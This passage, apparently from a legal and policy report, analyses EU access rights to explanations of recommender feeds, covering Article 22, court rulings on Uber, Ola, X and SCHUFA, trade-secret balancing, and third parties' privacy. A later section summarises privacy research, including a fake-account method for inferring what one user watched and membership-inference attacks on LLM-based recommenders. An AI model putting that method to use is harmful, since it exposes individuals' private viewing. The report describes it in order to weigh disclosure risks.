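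Meta's complaint that the draft lacks clear criteria for a significant effect is harder to dismiss. Ecommerce Europe (2025), which represents online retailers, shares the board's concern about significant impacts but wants criteria that take account of a system's context, purpose and actual effect on users. Companies and business associations sent 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation, and the EDPB (2026) lists Article 22 among their main concerns. In response, the board clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks. It also added a footnote on Article 22 to the advertising section to address criticism that it had read the article too broadly.

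There is some evidence that the threshold is lower than Meta suggests. CK was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, which matters much less than a mortgage or a university place, yet her case still went through the courts as one about an Article 22 decision. But the CJEU was not asked whether the refusal was significant enough, and refusing someone a contract has a more definite consequence than showing them one video before another.

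Whether a feed has a significant effect depends largely on whether a court looks at one ranking or many. Swapping two videos in a single ranking changes only the order in which the user sees them. Narayanan's estimate that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms also suggests that a single recommendation rarely matters much. Over several years, though, the same system may choose hundreds of thousands of videos for one person, and the 2018 test includes prolonged effects and effects on behaviour. The EDPB's guidance on adverts treats the use of a person's known vulnerabilities as a reason to find a significant effect. If that also applies to feeds, the strongest claim would come from a viewer in a personal crisis whose feed filled up with videos about self-harm.

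Such a claim would be hard to prove, because the user would have to show how the feed affected them, and much of the evidence would be in the platform's logs. It would also require a different explanation. Knowing that 20 minutes of gardening separates A from B would not help someone understand how their recommendations became darker over six months. The platform would have to reconstruct how each evening's viewing affected the next evening's feed.

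A court might also hesitate to apply Article 22 to feeds because it does much more than require explanations. If it covered every personalised feed, platforms would need a contract that makes the ranking necessary, a law that authorises it or the user's explicit consent. Platforms relying on a contract or consent would also have to offer human intervention to anyone who contested a ranking. Meta similarly objects that human review of billions of content moderation decisions is impossible. A broad reading of "at least" would avoid this difficulty, since a court could then require an explanation of a feed without applying the rest of Article 22. The CJEU has not adopted that reading, and its answer in Dun & Bradstreet covers only decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

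Digital rights groups have mostly criticised feeds on grounds other than Article 22. In its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), EDRi, a network of such groups, objects that the draft presents recommender systems as useful without mentioning that companies also use them to maximise screen time and sell products. It asks the board to assess whether large-scale personalisation without consent is compatible at all with the GDPR's principles of fairness and data minimisation. EDRi does not argue directly that a feed is an Article 22 decision, and it doesn't need to, because those principles apply whether or not a feed has significant effects. But a finding that personalisation is unfair would not explain why one item ranked above another in a user's feed.

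### Creators and workers

People who earn money through a platform can show significant effects much more easily than viewers can. If the maker of video C lives on advertising revenue, they lose income when fewer feeds include C. Identifying a decision about the creator is harder than showing this effect. When the toy platform leaves C out of one user's feed, it relies on predictions about that user. If it changes the weight on shares for everybody, the creator's loss is a side effect of a general rule.

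A creator has a better case when the platform labels their account in a way that lowers the score of everything they post, because that is a decision about one person, probably based on data about them. Platforms sometimes do this without notice, a practice known as shadow banning. The EU rulings most relevant to feeds concern either this kind of restriction or drivers who get their work through an app. None concerns a viewer who asked about the ordinary ranking of a feed.

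### Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to find out how the companies' software assigned rides, set fares and rated drivers. Their access to information about the software's logic depended on whether these processes had legal or similarly significant effects (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The district court decided in 2021 that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers did not have such effects.

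The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. According to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, published by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), the court recognised the drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems used for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, among other purposes. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the requests against Uber, which covered upfront prices, average ratings and "batched matching", which assigns a group of waiting passengers to a group of nearby drivers. Ola had to explain how it used two profiles of each driver, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

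Batched matching resembles a recommender system in that software compares many possible pairings and picks some of them, and a single pairing may make little difference to anyone. But a driver's income comes from these pairings, so it is easier to argue that they matter together. The ruling therefore gives some support to people who want courts to consider a feed's cumulative effect, although most viewers, unlike the drivers, cannot point to lost earnings.

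In a separate case decided the same day, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, costing them significant income. Uber maintained that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court held that this involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that human involvement has to be meaningful to take a decision outside Article 22. A platform could not avoid the article just by having an employee approve each account restriction that its software proposes.

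The drivers had trouble getting the information even after they won. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. That order arose from the automated dismissal of two drivers, one in Portugal and one in the UK.

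### Danny Mekić and X

The ruling closest to a social media feed concerns Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student whose account X hid from search suggestions without telling him. In 2023 he wrote an opinion piece for *de Volkskrant* criticising a proposed EU law against child abuse, which he believed would allow mass surveillance. He posted about it on X, and other users soon told him that they could no longer find his account (Leiden University, 2025).

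Mekić asked X for his data in October 2023, considered the response inadequate, and took the company to court without a lawyer. On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It ordered X to give him information about the automated decision to restrict his account, including the factors it had considered, as Article 15(1)(h) and Article 22 require. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X also had to provide insight into his "reputation scores", the labels on his account and records from Guano, an internal system that tracks X's monitoring actions on an account. If X did not comply within a month, it would owe €4,000 a day.

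This is more than a counterfactual would have given him. Mekić could use the factors to contest the restriction, and the labels and Guano records to check whether X's explanation matched what it had done to his account. The order did not cover the general ranking model. Mekić's readers could not use the order to find out why X ranked his posts above or below other people's, although the restriction also changed what they saw.

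The same court ruled a day later that X had also broken the DSA by hiding his account from search suggestions without giving him reasons (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). In a similar case about a user's reduced reach, a court in Ghent, Belgium, found that Meta had not disclosed its use of automated decisions, the logic behind them, or their expected consequences (BDK Advokati, *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*). Two national courts have therefore applied the rules on automated decisions to reduced visibility on social media, which Meta's response to the EDPB places well below the threshold for those rules.

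X appealed against the decision on Mekić's data and lost. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered it to give him extensive access (Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*). By then, two and a half years after his first request, Mekić had received only about 10% of the data X held on him, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The penalty for failing to hand over the rest is again €4,000 a day.

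## Trade secrets as a ground for withholding ranking details

A platform that must give a user a copy of their data, or an explanation, can still argue that part of the answer would reveal a trade secret. The toy platform could make this argument if the user asked it to explain the weighting, or asked for the nine predictions and three scores that would together reveal the weighting.

### The three-part test

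EU Directive 2016/943, which protects businesses against the theft and misuse of confidential information, defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

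Unpublished ranking code will usually qualify as a trade secret, because the directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of familiar components. This applies even though the big platforms all select, rank and assemble posts in much the same way, and even though a paper describes how Kuaishou merges its predictions. X has released some of its code and can now claim secrecy only for the parts it held back. Copyright also protects software, even after publication, but it restricts copying of the program itself, and a platform can explain in ordinary language what its program did without giving anyone a copy.

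It is harder to say whether the weights meet the second condition. A rival that learned the toy platform's weights of 1, 5 and 0.1 could not rebuild the platform's feed, because it would lack the prediction model and the user data behind it. But weights can reflect a lot of research. Facebook, for example, cut its reshare weight because of what it had learned about misinformation, and a competitor that knew the new weight would have had Facebook's conclusion without doing the research. So a court would probably accept that current weights have commercial value, though weights the platform abandoned years ago have much less.

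A feature list names the inputs to the model, such as how many minutes of gardening videos a user watched last week. Everyone in the industry knows that platforms use likes and viewing time, so a company can't treat those broad categories as secret. It has a better case for keeping a complete list with exact definitions secret, but it would still struggle to withhold the entries that mattered for the person asking, because the CJEU requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used.

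A user's own score is the weakest candidate for trade-secret protection. The toy platform may never have shown anyone that A scored 0.60 for this user, so the number is secret in the ordinary sense, but one person's score for one video on one evening seems to have little commercial value to a competitor. The platform is really concerned about what the score reveals when combined with other records, so it would do better to claim secrecy for the formula and argue that releasing the predictions and scores together would disclose it.

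### A limit on access, with a limit of its own

Article 15(4) of the GDPR provides that the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The article doesn't mention trade secrets, but Recital 63, in the law's preamble, includes them among those rights, along with the copyright that protects software. The recital adds that these considerations should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

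However, recital 35 in the preamble to the trade secrets directive provides that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their personal data. A dispute therefore can't be settled by showing that the material passes the three-part test or that it is personal data. Someone has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the user's interest in access in each case.

Recital 63 clearly prevents the toy platform from refusing an entire request because the scores might expose its weights. It would still have to send the user's age, viewing history and interest labels. The case is harder if the platform sends all of those but withholds everything that bears on the ranking. On a literal reading it has complied, because it has not refused "all information", but the CJEU's case law makes that reading difficult to defend. The court wants controllers, where possible, to communicate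 personal data in a way that does not infringe other people's rights, which suggests that a platform should look for a safe form of the scores before omitting them.

Article 15(4) also refers only to the copy. The right to an explanation of an automated decision comes from Article 15(1)(h), and the Vienna court in CK's case asked whether Article 15(4) limits that right too. The CJEU started from the principle that data protection is not an absolute right, rather than from the wording of Article 15(4), and applied the same balancing to explanations.

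### How companies used secrecy before 2025

For years, companies could invoke secrecy with little risk that anyone would check. For *The right of access in automated decision-making* (2022), Custers and Heijne surveyed data protection authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, between December 2020 and July 2021. They found that companies used trade secrets in particular to block or restrict access requests, and that what people received depended strongly on whether the company was willing to cooperate.

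Authorities in 21 of the 30 countries returned Custers and Heijne's survey. One question asked what controllers generally provide when a request involves automated decisions or profiling. Eight of the twelve authorities that answered on inferred data said that people receive it. This surprised Custers and Heijne, because a company can easily call an inference a trade secret. Only three of ten authorities said that people get a description of how the algorithm works, and none said that they get the code. These answers are regulators' impressions rather than a count of real requests, and nine authorities left the question blank. The researchers found case law on access to information about automated decisions only in Germany and the Netherlands.

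German case law favoured the companies. In 2014, before the GDPR, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated the algorithms and weights behind credit scores as trade secrets. SCHUFA continued to withhold them from people who made GDPR requests, as LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) records. In January 2025 a regional court in Nuremberg dismissed a man's claim against a credit agency, partly because, in its view, trade secrecy protected any further details. The decision on his appeal, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), recounts that reasoning but rests mainly on his failure to prove that the score had determined any decision. The CJEU ruled in CK's case six weeks after the regional court's judgment.

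### Who decides after Dun & Bradstreet

The first part of the CJEU's answer in Dun & Bradstreet set out what an explanation must contain. The second part, in paragraphs 67 to 76 of the judgment, deals with a controller that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It amounts to a procedure:

1. The controller identifies the information that it would otherwise owe the person but considers protected.
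2. It gives that information to the competent supervisory authority or court.
3. The authority or court examines it and weighs the person's rights against those of the company or third parties.
4. The authority or court decides how much the person may see.

The court adapted this from a 2023 ruling on evidence in civil lawsuits, under which a judge may look at personal data before deciding whether to show all or part of it to the other side. Supervisory authorities can already require a controller to provide any information they need for their work, and the GDPR binds their staff to professional secrecy during and after their employment.

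Under this procedure, the toy platform couldn't end a dispute by saying that its formula is confidential. If Article 22 covered its feed, it would have to show the regulator the formula, the predictions and the settings of any experiment the user was in. The regulator could then check whether the explanation matches what the system did, which neither the user nor CK could check.

Read literally, the judgment requires a company to submit the material whenever it claims secrecy, even if the person never complains. For a platform with millions of users, that could mean many submissions to the Irish regulator. Companies will probably wait until someone complains or sues, and the court did not rule this out. Even with the material, a judge may be unable to assess it. The Vienna court needed an expert to work out what CK should receive about one credit score. A file of ranking code and weights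 would not show how the code treated one user unless somebody ran it with that user's data.

The person requesting access may also never see the evidence the judge reviewed. Anticipating this, the Vienna court asked which rights CK should have if the authority reviewed the evidence inside what the court called a "black box". It proposed a minimum she should receive, including the input data and the influence of each factor on her rating. The CJEU merged that question with several others and set no such minimum. A user could therefore lose because of a document they have not read, and would have trouble pointing out a mistake in it.

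Companies that sue each other over stolen trade secrets have firmer guarantees of access to evidence. If a court restricts access to confidential documents, Article 9 of the trade secrets directive requires it to let at least one person from each side and their lawyers see them. That rule covers lawsuits about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of trade secrets, so it would not automatically help someone who sues for access to their own data. A national court could take the same approach and let the user's lawyer or an expert read the formula under a duty of confidentiality. Even that would be of limited use to an auditor, who would not be free to publish what they learned.

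### Why Austria could not decide in advance

Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act made it easier for companies to refuse access. It ruled out access "as a rule" if an answer would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or someone else. A company that showed it had a secret could expect to win, whatever the person requesting access stood to lose.

The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. EU law requires a case-by-case balance, so a member state can't definitively prescribe the result. The GDPR does let member states restrict the right of access by legislation to protect the rights of others, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. The Austrian provision settled the balance before anyone had made a request. The words "as a rule" allowed exceptions, but secrecy still came first in every ordinary case.

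By the same reasoning, if a parliament can't set one outcome for all requests, a platform can hardly do so with a standard reply that its algorithms are confidential.

### The German SCHUFA judgments

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases, numbered I ZR 227/25 to 230/25, in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the court sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden. ntv's same-day report, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), led with the overturned judgments, but the court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

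*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's summary, describes the lead case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had passed to its customers in the previous year. It rated each type of data about him, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "--". For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most, but not the algorithm itself.

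The Federal Court overturned that order mainly because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected the man. The judges held that a person has a right to the explanation only if someone else relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with that person. They also found two parts of the order too vague, including the reference to criteria that influence the score "most", and gave the claimants a chance to reword their demands.

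If a score had that effect, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate. The company would have to explain how it reached each rating, how it weighs the types of data against one another, and why scores for the same person differ so widely. As under Dun & Bradstreet, it would not have to disclose a complex formula. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. Even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, so a court or authority has to balance the interests.

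No court has yet carried out that balancing for SCHUFA's weights. The company could return to Dresden with a narrower claim, for example that one particular weighting is secret and valuable, and submit it for confidential review. The judgments therefore establish that a person can properly ask under Article 15(1)(h) how much one factor counted compared with another, but not that anyone will receive a number. That question is close to what a platform user would want to know about likes, shares and viewing time.

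The judges made it easier to prove that a score mattered. Six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's, had demanded proof about a bank's internal decisions that people could not realistically obtain. Now people only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal or other adverse decision followed at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. The presumption could help job applicants whom a recruitment site had ranked for an employer, but it does little for people who use an ordinary feed, because their difficulty is showing a significant effect.

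### A score that nobody else uses

SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it never sends to customers and produces only to inform the person concerned. In the lead case, this score was 20.22%. If SCHUFA's account is correct, the Federal Court sees no right to an explanation of the score, because no bank or shop could have relied on it. The court in Dresden has to establish whether the account is correct. If it is, SCHUFA would not have to explain the only score it produces for consumers, which would be an odd result for them.

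Platforms may have records of the same kind, possibly including the political labels in X's 2025 code, which had no apparent effect on ranking. A platform may also let a new model score posts in the background before using it in anyone's feed. Such records can still be personal data, and a user could ask for a copy. On the Federal Court's reasoning, however, the user could not demand an explanation of how the platform calculated them as long as nothing depended on the result.

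Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that this turns the right of access into a tool for limiting damage after the event. She argues that people should be able to question the systems that assess them before a loan falls through, and that the judges have ruled out such preventive control. She is right about the effect, but it results from the link between Article 15(1)(h) and Article 22, not from any special respect for business secrets. The Federal Court also left little room for the broader reading of "at least" that would help users of ordinary feeds, because it required an automated decision in every case.

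A new German provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Germany's data protection authorities read it as a further exception to the ban on automated decisions, not as a legal basis for processing personal data (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026)). It may make more automated scoring lawful, but that should not defeat a request for an explanation because, according to Pfitzer, the Federal Court held that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the decision was permitted.

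### The Bayreuth method

A lower court had already gone further. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth heard the case of a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused by all of them. It ordered SCHUFA to tell her, for every score it had sent to those banks, which of her data it had used and what the score would have been without each item, and awarded her €3,000 in damages. According to the published summary of the judgment, the agency's trade secrets do not bar her claim.

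The Federal Court is more cautious on secrecy because it requires a balance, whereas LG Bayreuth saw no obstacle. The two courts are closer on the base score. The Bayreuth judge remarked that SCHUFA may calculate whatever scores it likes until it sends one to a customer and the score has a significant effect on a business decision.

The Bayreuth court's method would work quite well for a feed. Without the user's gardening history, A's expected viewing time would fall from 3 minutes to nothing and its score from 0.60 to 0.30, so the feed would show B and C. The user would learn that A was there because of the gardening videos, and the platform would not have to publish its formula. The judge also foresaw that removing a single item may change almost nothing when there are many like it, a problem that is worse on a video platform than at a credit agency. If the user had watched 29 minutes of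 gardening instead of 30, A would have scored 0.59. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and give the score without the whole group.

This method can still reveal secrets. A user who learns that A loses 0.30 points without the gardening history, and who has also obtained the 3-minute prediction through a copy of their data, can divide 0.30 by 3 to get the weight on viewing time, 0.1.

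### Rivals and spammers

Platforms have two main arguments for keeping ranking details secret, and they call for different answers.

The first argument for withholding ranking details is that rivals would copy them. Trade secret law was made to address this concern, which is strongest for the trained model, because it is trained on the behaviour of millions of people and is very expensive to reproduce. But explaining rankings to an individual user never requires disclosing the model. The public could learn a lot about a platform's priorities from the weights it applies to the model's predictions, while a rival would gain comparatively little, because the weights only work with that platform's predictions. X may have had its own reasons for publishing its weights in August 2026, and doing so doesn't make another company's weights less secret, but it does make it harder to argue that no platform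 could survive the disclosure.

The second argument is that spammers and other manipulators would exploit the details. Suppose the maker of video C wants it to appear first, but C scores 0.40 and A scores 0.60. C could catch up through likes if its predicted chance of a like rose from 30% to 50%, but its predicted chance of a share would only have to rise from 1% to 5%. Someone who knows the weights will therefore spend their money on fake shares. After X's August release, anyone could see how much weight copied links carried and have followers or bots copy them.

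Information can be valuable because it is secret if it stops working once people know it, so ranking weights that resist manipulation may pass the three-part trade-secret test for that reason alone. The platform can also point to the interests of other users, who would see more spam if the weights were disclosed. These interests belong in the balance under Article 15(4) whether or not the weights are a trade secret.

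The argument that disclosure helps manipulators is most persuasive for rules that detect abuse. If a platform tells a spammer that it restricted their account for posting one link more than twenty times an hour, the spammer will stay within that limit. Manipulators can learn about ordinary ranking without disclosure by posting hundreds of videos, varying one thing at a time and seeing what spreads. Most viewers lack the resources to do this. Secrecy may therefore keep honest users uninformed for longer than professional spammers, although it still makes the spammers' work slower and more expensive.

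Confidential review meets both concerns in part, because neither rivals nor spammers see what the regulator sees. The regulator can then choose what to release. For video A, there are at least four possibilities:

| Released to the user | What the user learns | Does it reveal the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The three factors by name | Likes, shares and viewing time all counted | No |
| Each factor's part in A's score | Half came from viewing time, a third from likes and a sixth from shares | Not unless the user also has A's predictions |
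| The nine predictions and the final order | How the platform expected the user to react to each video | Only within a range |
| The nine predictions and the three scores | The same, plus how close the videos were | Yes |

The second option is probably the best compromise for a single request. It shows the user that viewing time did most to put A first, without revealing the company's numbers. But the regulator must track what else the user has received, because the fractions and A's three predictions together give the exact ratio between the weights. The third option is less risky for one evening. A user who already knew the weights on likes and viewing time could conclude from the order only that the weight on shares lies between 3 and 7.5. With the orders from thousands of evenings, a group of users could narrow that range considerably. A regulator or platform that handles each case separately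 could miss this.

A regulator could also release ranking weights after the platform retires them, or after a fixed delay. A user who asks about last year's ranking needs last year's weights, which are less useful to a spammer once the platform has changed them. Access disputes can be slow, as Mekić's was, so the weights in question may be out of date by the time a dispute is resolved. The platform would have to keep a record of old weights, and it could reasonably object to releasing them if they were still close to the current ones.

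Companies can also reduce the secrecy problem by simplifying their systems. According to a presentation by Blasek (2025), SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores. Since spring 2026, it has been replacing its old model with a score based on twelve criteria, though Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA advertises. A social media company could not easily cut its model down to twelve inputs without making its predictions worse, but it could simplify how it combines those predictions, as the toy platform does with its three weights.

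### California's line between inferences and methods

In March 2022, California's Attorney General issued an opinion on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents a right to know what personal information a business holds about them. He concluded that this right covers inferences the business generates itself and uses to build a profile of the person, but that the business does not have to reveal the algorithm behind them. A business that wants to withhold the inferences as trade secrets has to prove that they are. The toy platform would have to disclose the label "cooking" but not the program that assigned it. The opinion does not bind courts. The European cases lead to much the same result for labels.

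California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules let people ask about the logic of a "significant decision", one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. This doesn't cover the order of videos in an entertainment feed, and the rules expressly exclude advertising. A business that owes an explanation may withhold trade secrets, as well as information that would weaken its defences against fraud and other malicious activity. The GDPR has no explicit exception for information that could help people manipulate a system, so a platform in Europe has to argue the point before a regulator or judge each time.

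## Other people's data as a ground for withholding

A user's records also describe other people, and their privacy gives a platform a reason to withhold material even where it has no trade secret to protect. Message threads and comments include what other people wrote, an uploaded address book can name people who have never used the platform, and an impression log lists the accounts whose posts the user saw. If someone reported the user for abuse, the report is about both of them. Other people also affect the ranking, because the 0.06 chance that the user will share video B is based on the behaviour of similar users.

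### Redaction before refusal

The limit on copies in Article 15(4) of the GDPR protects other people's personal data and the confidentiality of their correspondence as well as trade secrets. Article 20(4) sets the same limit on portability. Neither provision lets a platform leave out a record just because it mentions someone else. In its full guidelines on access, the EDPB accepts that data can relate to several people at once, and it expects a controller to go through three steps:

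1. Show that complying would harm another person's rights in this particular case. A general worry that it might is not enough.
2. Weigh the interests, including how likely and how severe the harm is, and try to reconcile them, for example by blacking out names.
3. If no such solution exists, decide which right prevails.

A controller that withholds anything must explain why within a month, giving reasons specific to the case. In its plain-language summary *Right of access* (2025), the EDPB tells organisations to consider redaction. Ireland's regulator wants organisations to use evidence and the specific context when they weigh the requester's rights against other people's, according to Mondaq's *A balancing act*.

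In the EDPB's examples, the outcome depends on the details of each case. A shop that records calls to its hotline can give a customer the full recording, including the employee's voice, because the employee is hard to identify and was only talking about work. An adult who grew up in the care of a youth welfare office can get their file, perhaps with the names of other children or social workers blacked out. But an employer may have to leave a colleague's testimony out of a performance review if it would reveal who gave it. A platform could make the same argument for withholding data that would reveal who reported a user for abuse.

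A platform has little reason to withhold a message thread to protect the user's friends, because the user has already read what those friends sent. If a thread contains something the user should not have, the platform can black out that passage and send the rest.

Explaining an automated decision can also conflict with protecting other people's data. In 2023 the EDPB took the view that Article 15(4) does not apply to the information in Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU nevertheless requires an authority or court to balance the interests involved, as it does for trade secrets. In CK's case, the expert wanted her to see a year of other people's scores, and the Vienna court asked whether the agency could disclose such data in pseudonymised form. That might work for a list of scores alone, but CK would also need the inputs to check the rule. The expert's examples of inputs were date of birth, address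 and sex, which together identify a person even without a name.

### Three similar users

A trained model cannot be redacted like a message thread, where each person's sentences can be found and blacked out. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers in response to everybody's behaviour, so no part of a value such as 0.06 belongs to one person and could be removed.

Before withholding the prediction altogether, a platform has to take the EDPB's first step and assess whether disclosure would adversely affect other people's rights. If the 0.06 summarises how a million people behaved, the user cannot learn anything about any one of them from it, so disclosure harms nobody's rights. The argument for withholding is much stronger when a result depends on only a few people.

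Suppose the toy platform adds a simple source of candidates, which finds the three people whose viewing histories are most like the user's and suggests what they watched, starting with the videos most of them watched. The user spends most evenings on videos about church bell-ringing, and the three closest matches are Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Video | Ana | Ben | Carla | Watched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
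| Bell-ringing for beginners | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| How to repair a bell frame | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Living with bipolar disorder | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The user asks why the third video appeared. The full explanation is that Carla watched it, and from this the user might guess something about her health. Without her name, the explanation is "one of the three people most like you watched this". But few people ring bells, so the user may suspect that the three are the other ringers at their own church. If Ana and Ben mention that they have never seen the video, the user would conclude that Carla watched it.

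Redacting more of the explanation gives the three little extra privacy, because anyone who knows how this recommender works can conclude from the recommendation alone that one of them watched the video.

The platform could protect Carla by using a larger group. If the recommendation came from 3,000 similar users, it could safely tell the user that 40 of them had watched the video. It would still have to be careful about updates. If the count rose to 41 overnight and the user knew that Carla had been the only active member of the group that evening, the user could infer that she had watched the video.

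### What recommendations give away

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) was the first study to measure how much such changes reveal about individuals. It examined public lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought", which combine the behaviour of thousands of people and name nobody. The attacker in the study already knows some of what a person has bought or read, perhaps from public reviews, and watches the lists attached to those items. When a new item rises on several of the lists at about the same time, the attacker infers that the person has just bought or read it.

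The researchers tested this on people whose real choices they could check, and on a recommender they built themselves from old Netflix ratings.

| System | People tested | What the attacker knew | What the attacker inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a personalisation site | 5 volunteers and 8 simulated users | 15 or 30 answers each | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 200 books each | 58 books per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
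| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users | Each user's 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 557 correct tracks at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Simulated recommender | About 1,570 active users in a sample of 10,000 | A random half of each user's ratings | 4.5% of one month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

On Amazon, the researchers could not check customers' purchases, but in three cases the customer later reviewed the item the algorithm had inferred they bought. One of these customers had reviewed many gay-themed books and films, and the inferred purchase was another such film. He was open about this interest, but someone else might not have been.

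These numbers justify limited concern. The attacker had to know a lot about the target beforehand. On Hunch, the method got 78% of the simulated users' answers right even when it guessed every one, but on Last.fm and the simulated recommender, most inferences were wrong unless the attacker made only a few. The method worked best for obscure items, where one person's action changes a list the most. Last.fm was a hard target partly because it usually updated its lists only about once a month and tended not to publish them for unpopular tracks. A platform that wants to explain its recommendations safely could likewise delay the figures and leave out small groups.

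Calandrino and colleagues also describe a more direct attack on recommenders that look for the most similar users. In the bell-ringing example, the attacker would open three accounts and fill each with videos that Carla is known to have watched. The three users most similar to each fake account would then probably be the other two fakes and Carla, so any recommended video that the attacker had not added to the fake accounts must be one that Carla watched. About eight known items are enough to single out an average user among hundreds of thousands.

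Modern feeds mix far more signals than this, and much of the later research addresses the narrower question of membership inference, which is whether an outsider can tell if a model's training data included a particular person or action. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen et al., 2025) surveys the attacks and explains why their results are hard to interpret. Two people with similar tastes may get similar recommendations even if the model learned from only one of them, and popular items are recommended to everybody. So a recommendation that closely fits someone's history does not prove that the model was trained on that history.

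Some newer recommenders use a language model and put users' past choices directly into its instructions, which brings new risks. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), He, Fang and colleagues devised two attacks that test whether a particular person's history is in those instructions. They tried both attacks on open-source models with three standard datasets and found the threat realistic.

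Little of this research justifies refusing an ordinary access request. The attack in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, requires the victim's past interactions and recommendations, and a user who receives only their own file has neither. A platform has a better case for caution with exact scores. Outside attackers often see only the top of a ranked list, so someone who requested the scores for hundreds of fake accounts would have much more information. Rounding the scores or checking for fake accounts would remove much of that risk while still giving real users an answer.

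### When a user passes the file on

A user has already seen the messages a friend sent them, but a university that receives the user's file as a data donation has not. The friend never agreed to take part and may not know that the study exists. A complete file can give researchers the friend's name, what they wrote and when, and photographs of them.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), revised in 2017, apply Article 20(4) to this situation. A webmail service should give a user their whole contact directory, and a bank should include transfers from other people in the data it provides, because the user will normally go on using the data for the same personal purposes. The limits fall mainly on the organisation that receives the data next, which needs its own legal basis for processing data about the other people and may not use their details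 for marketing or to build profiles of them.

One sentence in the guidelines goes further, allowing another organisation to process such data only if the data stay under the user's sole control and serve purely personal or household needs. Read literally, this would prevent a university from studying a donated message thread at all. But the guidelines' examples involve marketing and social networks, not research, and a court might accept a different legal basis for a well-protected study. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by not collecting the messages.

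Removing personal information from a file afterwards is laborious. Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas (2024), in *How to Drill Into Silos*, wanted to publish sample files from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and LinkedIn. They set up accounts for two invented people, let them chat only with other research accounts, and deleted all other messages before publication. Identifying details still turned up in a Facebook folder named after the account's username and in Amazon PDF files, which the researchers replaced with edited screenshots. Even then, they could not rule out that someone might identify the people behind the accounts. The risk would be greater with real donors who had exchanged messages with their friends.

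Many donation projects therefore filter the file on the donor's device. The social scientist Laura Boeschoten and her colleagues developed software that opens the file in the donor's browser and extracts only the fields the study needs. The donor sees the extracted data and can delete entries or refuse to donate before anything reaches the researchers. A study of the toy platform's feed could take the list of videos shown, with times and positions, without the messages or address book. If the researchers need to know whether a friend's share brought a video into the feed, the software can replace the friend's name with "contact 12".

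The filter depends on the file's layout. If the platform moves usernames to a different folder, the filter may miss them, so someone has to test it against new files. It also can't remove a name that the donor typed into a search box unless it drops or scans the searches too.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

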